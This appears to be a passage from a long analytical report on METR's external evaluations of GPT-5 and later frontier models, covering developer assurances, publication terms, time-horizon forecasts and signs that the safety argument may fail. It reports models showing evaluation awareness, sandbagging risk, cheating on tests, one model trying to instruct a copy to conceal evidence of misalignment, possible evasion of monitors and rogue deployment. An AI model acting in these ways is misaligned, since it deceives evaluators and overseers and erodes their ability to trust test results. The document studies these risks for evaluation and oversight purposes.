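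Evaluation awareness has since become a more pressing problem. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was over Anthropic's alignment tests, which it thought the model's evaluation awareness might have weakened. It recommended investigating evaluation awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning more deeply. In June, METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

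METR found it reassuring that such misconduct was still easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Transformer pointed to an Apollo finding that complicates this reassurance. Sol's outputs mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5's did. Apollo, as quoted by Forkast, said this could mean that the model is less aware of tests or that its awareness is less visible to evaluators. Forkast claims that the model has learned not to reveal its awareness, but Apollo's statement leaves both explanations open.

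The review of GPT-5 worked as well as it did because the model often wrote down what it had noticed, including the name of METR's own task. If later models stop doing this, clean traces will be much weaker evidence that a model was trying. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading monitors, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

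## Relying on what OpenAI said and allowed

In August 2025, METR didn't have that kind of access, so it gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about gpt-5-thinking and its training. OpenAI summarised some of its answers in the system card. The summary lists three assumptions that METR considered important for judging the risk, with examples of what OpenAI told METR in support of each. The last column below shows which part of METR's argument would fail if the assumption were false.

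| METR's assumption | What OpenAI said in support | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or otherwise make METR's results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces | The premise that the traces raised no serious doubt, and with it the use of the score as an upper limit |
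| Nobody had reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to sandbag or to sabotage research | The measured abilities fitted the trend expected from effective training compute, and OpenAI saw no particular reason why the traces would be harder to monitor than METR would assume | The premise that the model was an on-trend improvement, and the argument that it could not have faked its results |
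| METR's results agreed with the evidence that OpenAI's own researchers had | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance | The premise that the model fell short of dangerous ability by a reasonable margin |

### How much weight each assurance can bear

OpenAI's assurance about training matters most because METR's two main kinds of evidence depend on it. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep misaligned reasoning out of its traces, the lack of clear signs of sandbagging in 789 runs would be weak evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging. METR would also have much less reason to treat the time horizon as an upper limit.

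OpenAI ruled out only "direct" training pressure on the model's reasoning. It had trained gpt-5-thinking to be less deceptive by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding without the necessary network access, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not finish. In OpenAI's tests, the rate of deception on coding tasks was 47% for o3 and 17% for gpt-5-thinking. Rewarding a model's actions can also change how it reasons beforehand, and OpenAI's statement does not rule out such indirect pressure. The assurance could therefore be false without anyone at OpenAI lying, because the staff who answered might not have known about a side effect of the training.

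The assurance about a jump in ability rests on effective training compute, which outsiders can only estimate. This is the computing power a company uses for training, adjusted for better methods that get more out of the same power. A forecast based on it doesn't depend on how hard the model tried in METR's tests.

But the trend describes general ability, while METR's assumption is specifically about sandbagging and sabotage. A model might improve smoothly overall and still become much better at one skill. The statement about monitoring is weaker still, because it rests on having no particular reason to expect a problem rather than on having tested for one. OpenAI tested how informative the traces were, and the results mildly support the statement, but it published them only after releasing the model.

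The assurance about contrary evidence is easier to accept, because METR's margin protects its conclusion even if OpenAI interpreted the assurance loosely. OpenAI's summary doesn't define a "drastic" improvement. If OpenAI had a tool that tripled the model's time horizon and didn't consider that drastic, GPT-5's horizon would have been 6 hours 51 minutes, about a sixth of the 40-hour level. The margin would not help if OpenAI had not looked for contrary evidence, but OpenAI had run its own tests of AI self-improvement and found only modest gains.

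### Why the answers raised METR's confidence

METR told OpenAI that the background information had given it "much higher confidence" in its conclusions than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. The checklist was new, according to METR's progress report for that summer. The information matters because a test shows what a model did with the tools and time the tester gave it. To argue that the model could do no more, the tester also needs to know about better tools, unusual training and unpublished results, and only the developer can supply all of this information.

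A written answer has some value even if nobody checks it, because it commits OpenAI to a specific claim that staff or later evidence could contradict. OpenAI therefore has a reason to be careful, though its answer could still be wrong.

OpenAI describes METR as having requested and reviewed the information. In November 2025 METR said more explicitly, about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and had assumed for the purposes of the assessment that they were true. It had little time to check them, having sent that checklist on November 5, received answers to the "most critical portions" on November 10 and given OpenAI a draft of its report on November 14. This account applies only to the later model, but an outside tester could hardly have verified several of the August statements about GPT-5 in three weeks.

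The November checklist also gives a fuller set of assurances. METR added an assumption that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage safety, security or the gathering of evidence at OpenAI. In support, OpenAI said that it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. Another new assurance concerned METR's forecast of future growth. The published examples for GPT-5 include nothing about how OpenAI would use the model internally, although METR assessed GPT-5 for sabotage. METR may have asked about this in August too, since OpenAI published only examples.

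In the August list, OpenAI said it knew of no technique or tool that would drastically improve performance. In the November list, it said it had shared any such technique or tool with METR. This small change made the assurances more useful, because an evaluator can try out a tool it has received. The November list also seems to contain a mistake, because OpenAI's statement about monitoring still refers to GPT-5's reasoning traces instead of the new model's.

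### The terms of publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published the same day as METR's November report, describes the company's general terms for outside testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI names METR's GPT-5 report as one it reviewed this way.

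The post also includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with testers. One excerpt requires the tester to get written approval before publishing, and it treats the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR's contract may have differed.

Once GPT-5 was public, anyone could measure its time horizon without OpenAI's permission, and METR did so again in January 2026. Under a contract like this, OpenAI would still control the use of whatever METR had learned privately, including the assurances and any reasoning traces that the public could not see. METR needed the assurances and traces to show that the score was trustworthy.

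METR described such terms most fully for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the team would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. It thinks it is very reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental leaks.

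Even so, OpenAI would have had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the November evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". The warning probably applies to the GPT-5 evaluation too, since OpenAI also reviewed that report. But METR gave an assurance that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions only for the November report.

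### METR's independence

METR takes no compensation for its evaluations. OpenAI says that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the result. However, OpenAI counts credits for using its models as compensation, while METR accepts access and tokens from companies without counting them as such.

An AI company would find it hard to put financial pressure on METR by withdrawing free tokens, because METR has other income. According to METR's page about itself, a small part of that income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and METR can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

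Withdrawing access would hurt more. When METR published its Frontier Risk Report in 2026, it said that its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected the project's design and some smaller decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also said it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

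METR faced the same incentive in August 2025. The incentive could not easily distort a time horizon much, because other people could test the public model. METR could more easily soften a judgement such as "unlikely", or its choice of what level counts as dangerous, without noticing. On the other hand, METR reported that GPT-5 cheated on tasks and sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and OpenAI included both findings in its own system card. But neither finding threatened the overall conclusion, so they show only that OpenAI tolerated some bad news.

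### Arguments over the arrangement

METR called the November evaluation a pilot and "an excellent step forward". It favoured trying out how outside evaluations work and what they cover without the added friction of a formal oversight relationship. If there had been no agreement, everyone would probably have had less information at the time. METR could have tested GPT-5 only after release, and the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of everything that happened in training.

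Companies also have reason to be careful about what they share, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

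One objection is that OpenAI can filter what the public sees about its own models. If it had blocked a worrying METR report on another model, METR's public record would make OpenAI look better than it should. This possibility doesn't make the GPT-5 findings false, but it does make the lack of an alarming report weaker evidence that METR never had cause for alarm.

A different objection is that METR tested the wrong model for some of the threats it considered. Research automation and sabotage would begin inside OpenAI, with the best model available to its staff, which may be more capable than the one the company is about to release. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before the public gets them.

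METR's fourth conclusion partly answers this objection. It covers a stronger internal model as long as that model was no further ahead of gpt-5-thinking than gpt-5-thinking was ahead of o3. None of OpenAI's published assurances about GPT-5 mentions unreleased models, so readers can't tell whether this condition held. The objection is therefore strongest when METR's work is read as a judgement on OpenAI as a whole, but the evaluation still holds as a judgement on GPT-5 and slightly better models.

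### A review from outside

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case shows what evaluators can do with almost no help from the developer. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of one person's time in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim for them before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on what DeepMind had published.

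The reviewers spent much of that time trying to work out things that a developer could have told them. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its safety case, so they chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "the AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools and memory. They didn't know whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research.

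*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* distinguishes doing badly on tests from lacking an ability in practice. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. The safety case also did not prove that the model was not sandbagging.

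METR's evidence on GPT-5 has the same gap between test and practice, but the traces and assurances help narrow it. OpenAI's answers addressed whether better tools existed and whether training had distorted the results, which DeepMind's reviewers could ask about but not settle. Unlike METR, those reviewers could publish criticism of the developer's reasoning without the company's approval. They were also checking DeepMind's argument, whereas METR wrote its own.

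The reviewers recommend that a developer that must keep evidence secret should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders. OpenAI does much of this in its list of assurances. The reviewers also think that tests of a finished model cannot justify high-stakes deployment without evidence about the organisation and the process that produced it. By that standard, written answers to a checklist are a weak substitute for examining how OpenAI trains and uses its models.

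### What changed in 2026

By the end of 2025, METR had begun planning to move away from evaluating single models. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed periodic assessments of each AI company as a whole. METR tried this in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. This addressed the objection about untested internal models, but too late for the GPT-5 evaluation.

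The four companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could redact its own non-public information, and could withdraw without any announcement until it approved the release of that information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Anthropic went further in October, giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object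 to them without revealing what they hide. The six employees keep their work separate from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

With access like this, evaluators could question the people who ran the training, compare their accounts and look for evidence that the company had overlooked, rather than rely on one written answer. They would still depend on the company to grant that access. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic's lowest tier, where the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started, covers narrow investigations and requires approval to publish.

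The older terms are still in use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from an internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. METR was able to disclose this in the study and describe the important redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)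 reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing a roadmap for others would make the risks worse.

METR has also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, which gives readers more reason to trust METR when it agrees with a company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

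Money is a separate problem for evaluators who, unlike METR, charge for their work. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

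OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state what claim the evaluation supports, which system and budget the testers used, and how they checked for problems such as cheating and sandbagging. It also recommends describing a score as a lower bound if the model is still improving as its budget grows. GPT-5's success had not completely levelled off in METR's tests, so its time horizon would need that label.

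OpenAI's recommended list doesn't include the terms of the evaluation, such as who could block publication or which statements the testers took on trust. METR's own proposal in October covers some of these terms. In it, METR asks developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5 illustrate the difficulty. An auditor with access to the records could check how much compute went into training, but it is much less clear what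 would count as checking that there was "no particular reason" to expect less monitorable traces.

OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators by mid-October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But OpenAI did let one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking the monitoring it uses to catch misaligned agents inside the company. On October 22, METR reported that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities.

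## Extending the conclusion to later models

Evaluators inside a company can study a model while its staff are already using it. METR got access to gpt-5-thinking only weeks before its public release, and by then the dangers METR was assessing could already have begun. A model speeds up AI research mainly when the company's own researchers use it, and it can sabotage their work only if they use it in that work. A thief can copy a model as soon as its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, are on a server.

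### Why testing just before release comes too late

The precautions against these dangers are tight security around the weights, limits on what staff let the model do, and close monitoring of its work. A company needs them by the time it starts using the model. If METR had found just before release that GPT-5 was dangerous, OpenAI could have cancelled the release, but it could not have undone its own earlier use of the model. OpenAI reports that METR saw this as a limitation of pre-release testing in general. METR thought that evaluators should judge these risks before or during training and leave a margin for further development.

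OpenAI's staff could have been working with a stronger model than GPT-5 for about six weeks before METR had access to it. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 19, 2025, 15 weeks after GPT-5, and METR first received an early version on November 4. METR assumed in its forecast that OpenAI might have had a model this capable for 60 days before release, or since about September 20. Until November 4, the only METR judgement that applied to such a model was the fourth conclusion of the GPT-5 evaluation, that a somewhat better model would probably be safe too.

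### How far the fourth conclusion reached

The fourth conclusion covered later models, provided that the improvement over gpt-5-thinking was no greater than the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. When METR restated this in November, it also required that there be no meaningful, risk-relevant change to the model's architecture or its "affordances", meaning what it has access to and can act on. OpenAI's summary leaves out this condition. The conclusion would therefore not cover a new model that had GPT-5's score but also had permission to change OpenAI's security systems.

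In the August figures, o3's horizon was 90 minutes and GPT-5's was 137, about 1.5 times as long. Another increase of that size would give a model with a horizon of about 3 hours 29 minutes, less than a tenth of the 40-hour level. Reaching 40 hours from GPT-5 would take nearly seven such increases in a row. METR's claim therefore relied on only a small part of the gap it had measured, which left room for error. In the rough stress test that raised GPT-5's horizon to just under nine hours, one more increase would give about 13 and a half hours, a third of the 40-hour level.

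METR later saw a flaw in defining the claim by ability gained. It said that forward-looking assessments should ideally set their limits in calendar time or computing power instead, "to avoid circularity". Someone has to measure how capable a new model is to find out whether the August claim covers it, and by then they hardly need the claim. The claim also doesn't indicate how soon OpenAI would have a model too capable to be covered.

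The step is also hard to measure. The system card put o3's horizon at 90 minutes, but Kwa and colleagues give around 110 in the published version of their paper, and METR measured 121 on its revised tasks. With 110 minutes for o3 and the August figure for GPT-5, the newer model's horizon would be only 1.25 times as long, compared with nearly 1.8 times on the revised tasks.

Limits based on time or computing power avoid both problems. Anyone can check whether a date has passed. A company knows how much computing power it plans to use before it starts training, so a limit on computing power could prompt a new assessment while precautions would still help. But a time limit fails if progress speeds up, and a limit on computing power misses gains from better methods unless the company counts those too, and outsiders cannot check that count.

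The August claim lasted about four months, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had been well within the claim's limit, with a time horizon about 1.2 times GPT-5's, but GPT-5.2 was roughly at the limit. METR first estimated GPT-5.2's horizon at 6 hours 34 minutes on the revised tasks, which was 1.84 times GPT-5's revised figure. GPT-5's horizon was 1.77 times o3's on the same tasks. The difference between these ratios is far smaller than the measurement error, so it does not show that GPT-5.2 exceeded the limit. A model just past the limit would not have been dangerous either, since its horizon would still have been about one-sixth of 40 hours.

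### How long the margin could last

A time horizon of 40 hours is 17.5 times GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, or 4.1 doublings. It is 11.2 times the revised figure of 214 minutes, or 3.5 doublings. The table shows how long those doublings would take, counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, at three rates that METR has reported.

| GPT-5's 50% horizon | Doublings to 40 hours | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
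|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 17 min (August 2025) | 4.1 | 29 months (January 2028) | 16–17 months (December 2026) | 12 months (August 2026) |
| 3 h 34 min (revised) | 3.5 | 24 months (August 2027) | 14 months (October 2026) | 10 months (June 2026) |
| 8 h (top of the revised interval) | 2.3 | 16 months (December 2026) | 9 months (May 2026) | 7 months (March 2026) |

The choice of rate matters more than the revision of GPT-5's score. Moving from the first row to the second shortens the time by two to five months, while using the fastest rate instead of the slowest shortens it by more than a year. The result is nearly the same for METR's second threshold for concern, 8 hours at 80% success, because GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes was 4.2 doublings below it.

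METR used similar data to find doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks. On the older suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give GPT-5's August figure about 15 months instead of 12. The revised tasks lowered METR's estimates for early models and raised them for recent ones, which steepens the trend even if the models improved no faster.

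METR published these rates before its March 2026 correction, which shortened recent models' horizons more than older models', so the true rates are probably a little lower. If horizons had doubled every 89 days for two years, applying the largest cut, 20%, only at the end of that period would lengthen the doubling time by about four days.

The fastest rate may not continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January revision, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times over while that spending is small, but later the spending can grow only about as fast as the whole computing budget.

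Even at a slower rate, models would have approached the 40-hour level before long, because their time horizons had already grown. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, assumed that horizons double every six or seven months and expected models that could do week-long tasks some time in 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, which is fewer than two doublings from 40, or about a year's progress at that rate.

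The faster rates are the right ones to plan with in a safety argument. An evaluator who plans for the fast rate when the slow one is correct tests too early and loses little, but the opposite mistake could leave a dangerous model in use for months before anyone tests it again. At the 89-day rate, GPT-5's margin would last less than a year, or only seven months measured from the top of its revised interval.

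None of these rates accounts for a sudden jump. By Lee's figures, GPT-3.5 could do tasks of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 tasks of about 4 minutes. That eightfold gain took a year and is the largest between successive leaders in METR's series. A single jump from GPT-5's level to 40 hours would have required an 11- to 17-fold gain. The record makes such a jump unlikely but can't rule it out, because it contains only about a dozen leading models.

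### The forecast of November 2025

When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR replaced the step from o3 to GPT-5 with a forecast covering the next six months. It wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI might have by then, assuming no exceptional breakthrough in methods and no unusually large increase in computing power. METR did this in three steps:

1. It redrew its results at random many times, as it does for its confidence intervals, a procedure called a hierarchical bootstrap. From each draw it estimated both how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past years and how long GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was.
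2. It extended the growth forward from that horizon, but dated the horizon 60 days early, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally for some time before release.
3. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile of the results, a value that only one draw in 40 exceeded.

METR's worst-case projection was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR estimated the growth rate and the starting point from the same draws because the two are related. For example, an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens the measured horizons of several models at once.

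A rough calculation shows how cautious the result was. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's central estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, and late September to April is about seven months. If horizons doubled every seven months, a model inside OpenAI would reach about 5 hours 24 minutes by April. If they doubled every four months, it would reach about 9 hours. To reach 13 hours 25 minutes, horizons would have had to double about every three months, or the model would have had to be better than METR's central estimate at the start. Doubling every three months looked like a worst case in November, but it is almost exactly the rate since 2024 that METR reported in January, although only on the revised tasks.

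The 60-day shift raises the forecast by a factor of about 1.2 if horizons double every seven months and 1.4 if they double every four. METR chose 60 days before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. OpenAI then shared confidential information that METR says let it judge the matter more confidently. If OpenAI's real lead had been four months and horizons were doubling every four months, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 1.4 even with the shift. Readers cannot check how long the lead was.

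The 97.5th percentile covers only the uncertainty from having a limited set of tasks and attempts, so it doesn't mean there was a 97.5% chance that OpenAI would stay below 13 hours 25 minutes. The calculation assumes that growth will continue at a steady rate and doesn't account for METR's doubts about that assumption. METR had been making such projections for only about eight months, and it warned that a breakthrough or a large increase in computing power could make the extrapolation very uncertain. It hoped to work with developers to judge from their development plans how likely such breaks from the trend were, and to catch them early.

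METR therefore based its conclusion on a more cautious upper limit of 20 hours, because it believed that most other ways of extending the trend would also give a limit below that. Twenty hours is half of the 40-hour level. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours, below the 8-hour level. From this it concluded that OpenAI's models over the next six months were unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to replicate on their own, and that the overall risk of an AI takeover from them was very low.

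One doubling does not take long, though. At four months per doubling, if a model was at METR's 20-hour ceiling in the spring of 2026, its successors would have reached 40 hours by late summer. The forecast was good for the six months METR claimed, but could not safely be extended much further.

### What happened by April 2026

METR's later measurements allow a partial check. All of the figures below come from the revised tasks and count cheating as failure.

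| Model | Developer | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

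OpenAI's three models all measured less than half of the forecast limit, so the forecast for OpenAI held by a wide margin between December and March. Their results on METR's tests hardly changed over that period. The figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex predate the March correction, so they are probably slightly too high.

METR made the forecast with the old tasks but measured these models on the new ones, so the comparison is inexact. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 3 hours 57 minutes on the new tasks, up from 2 hours 42 minutes on the old ones. Raising the forecast's limit in the same proportion would take it from 13 hours 25 minutes to nearly 20 hours, which makes OpenAI's models look even further below it. This adjustment is crude, because the new suite also has narrower intervals.

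The forecast for April is harder to check than the table suggests. It was about models inside OpenAI, which would have reached the public around June under METR's 60-day assumption. METR has published no horizon for GPT-5.5, and it warns that its public list is not a complete record of the most capable models. The next candidate is GPT-5.6 Sol, from late June, but because that model cheated, METR's estimates for it fall on both sides of the forecast limit, so the check is inconclusive for the models the forecast covered.

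Anthropic did better than OpenAI on METR's tests. Opus 4.6 was close to the limit. In an interview that Lee quotes, METR's Joel Becker put its time horizon at about 14.5 hours. That estimate probably predates the March correction, and it would have been over the unscaled limit. Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours, and METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

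Claude Mythos Preview was over the unscaled limit by any reading, but METR can't tell from its tasks whether the model was also over 20 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so METR can say little about how far a model's time horizon extends beyond 16 hours.

METR estimated the growth rate from OpenAI's models and drew its conclusion only about OpenAI's agents, so Anthropic's Mythos does not refute the forecast. But a reader who used the forecast to judge what AI in general could do by the spring of 2026 would have been misled. An AI takeover could begin at any company, so a forecast about one company is less reassuring when a competitor is ahead.

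Mythos's results also help settle which growth rate to use. METR's tasks could measure its 80% horizon better than its 50% horizon because the 80% horizon was shorter. The 80% horizon was nearly six times GPT-5's revised figure of 32 minutes, which is about 2.5 doublings in eight months, or roughly one every three months. Its 50% horizon was at least 4.5 times GPT-5's, which gives a doubling time of 3.7 months or less. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Mythos may have been unusually strong. But these increases fit the faster rates in the table much better than the seven-month rate, at which horizons would have slightly more than doubled.

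A 16-hour horizon is only 1.3 doublings below 40 hours, which is about five months of progress at four months per doubling, and less if Mythos's true horizon was longer. The gap was 3.5 to 4.1 doublings for GPT-5 and shrank to 1.3 within eight months of its release. The 80% measure leaves slightly more room, since 3 hours 6 minutes is 1.4 doublings below 8 hours.

The Frontier Risk Report provides one check on the forecast's conclusion that does not rely on time horizons. It covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, which is within the six months of the forecast. METR found that agents inside the four companies could not make a rogue deployment highly robust, which agrees with its November view that OpenAI's agents would be unable to hold on to resources against opposition. It also found that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. This is more worrying than "very low" risk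 suggests, although a rogue deployment is easier than rogue replication because it can run on the company's own computers.

This approach also removes two of the guesses in the November forecast. METR could test OpenAI's internal models instead of assuming how far they were ahead of its public ones, and it did not have to treat one company as the whole frontier. But the report assessed a single month and did not extend its conclusion to later months. METR expected agents to become substantially better at keeping a rogue deployment running in the coming months, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

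## Knowing when the argument stops holding

METR's argument about GPT-5 depended on facts that could change within months. In November 2025 METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because it saw no "risk-critical changes" in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. Five developments would undermine the argument, and most of them would appear first inside the company:

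| What would undermine the argument | How it would show itself | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Much longer time horizons | Models complete tasks that take people days, and the test suite runs out of harder ones | Anyone who tests the public model. For internal models, the developer and any evaluators it lets in |
| A break in the trend, from better methods or much more computing power | Scores rise faster than past growth predicts | The developer first, from models it has not released |
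| New tools or permissions | Agents act in systems that they could not reach before | The developer, and the owners of any outside systems the agents enter |
| Hidden or unreadable reasoning | Traces become vague, or omit things that the model's actions show it has worked out | The developer, and evaluators who can read the raw traces |
| False assurances | Records, staff or later tests contradict the developer's answers | Staff, and outsiders with access to staff and records |

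### Longer time horizons

Time horizons are now too long for the argument to work as it did in August 2025. The 40-hour level was 11 to 17 times GPT-5's time horizon. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating, and the interval around the lowest estimate reached 40 hours.

METR has since made its tests harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) presents new measurements of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and tasks that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement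 than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap exists partly because companies improve models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. This method is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm.

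A model could pass the 40-hour level on checkable tasks and still be unable to decide what a research team should work on, which weakens the link between time horizons and danger. This gap didn't matter for GPT-5, which was far below that level even on checkable tasks. For newer models, someone has to work out how much poor judgement about what to work on would hold back a research team.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. METR's second level of concern was 80% success at 8 hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

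These rates are much lower than benchmarks suggest. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, had a 50% time horizon of 5 hours 42 minutes on METR's tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed only 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks that month. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from data like this that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing.

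Part of the gap between benchmarks and real work may come from how people estimate task length. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, METR's outside testers would take much longer on the same tasks. The odds of success on real four-to-eight-hour tasks also rose 3.6-fold in seven months, and at that rate the success rate would reach 80% around September 2027. This calculation uses only two data points, but it suggests that the gap would delay the danger by about a year rather than prevent it.

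Outsiders may also learn late that a model has a long time horizon. METR warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may not measure a public model until some time after release, or may not measure it at all.

### A break in the trend

METR has found a break in the trend at Anthropic, where benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its researchers examined the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured the growth with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's report as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year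 as in the previous two.

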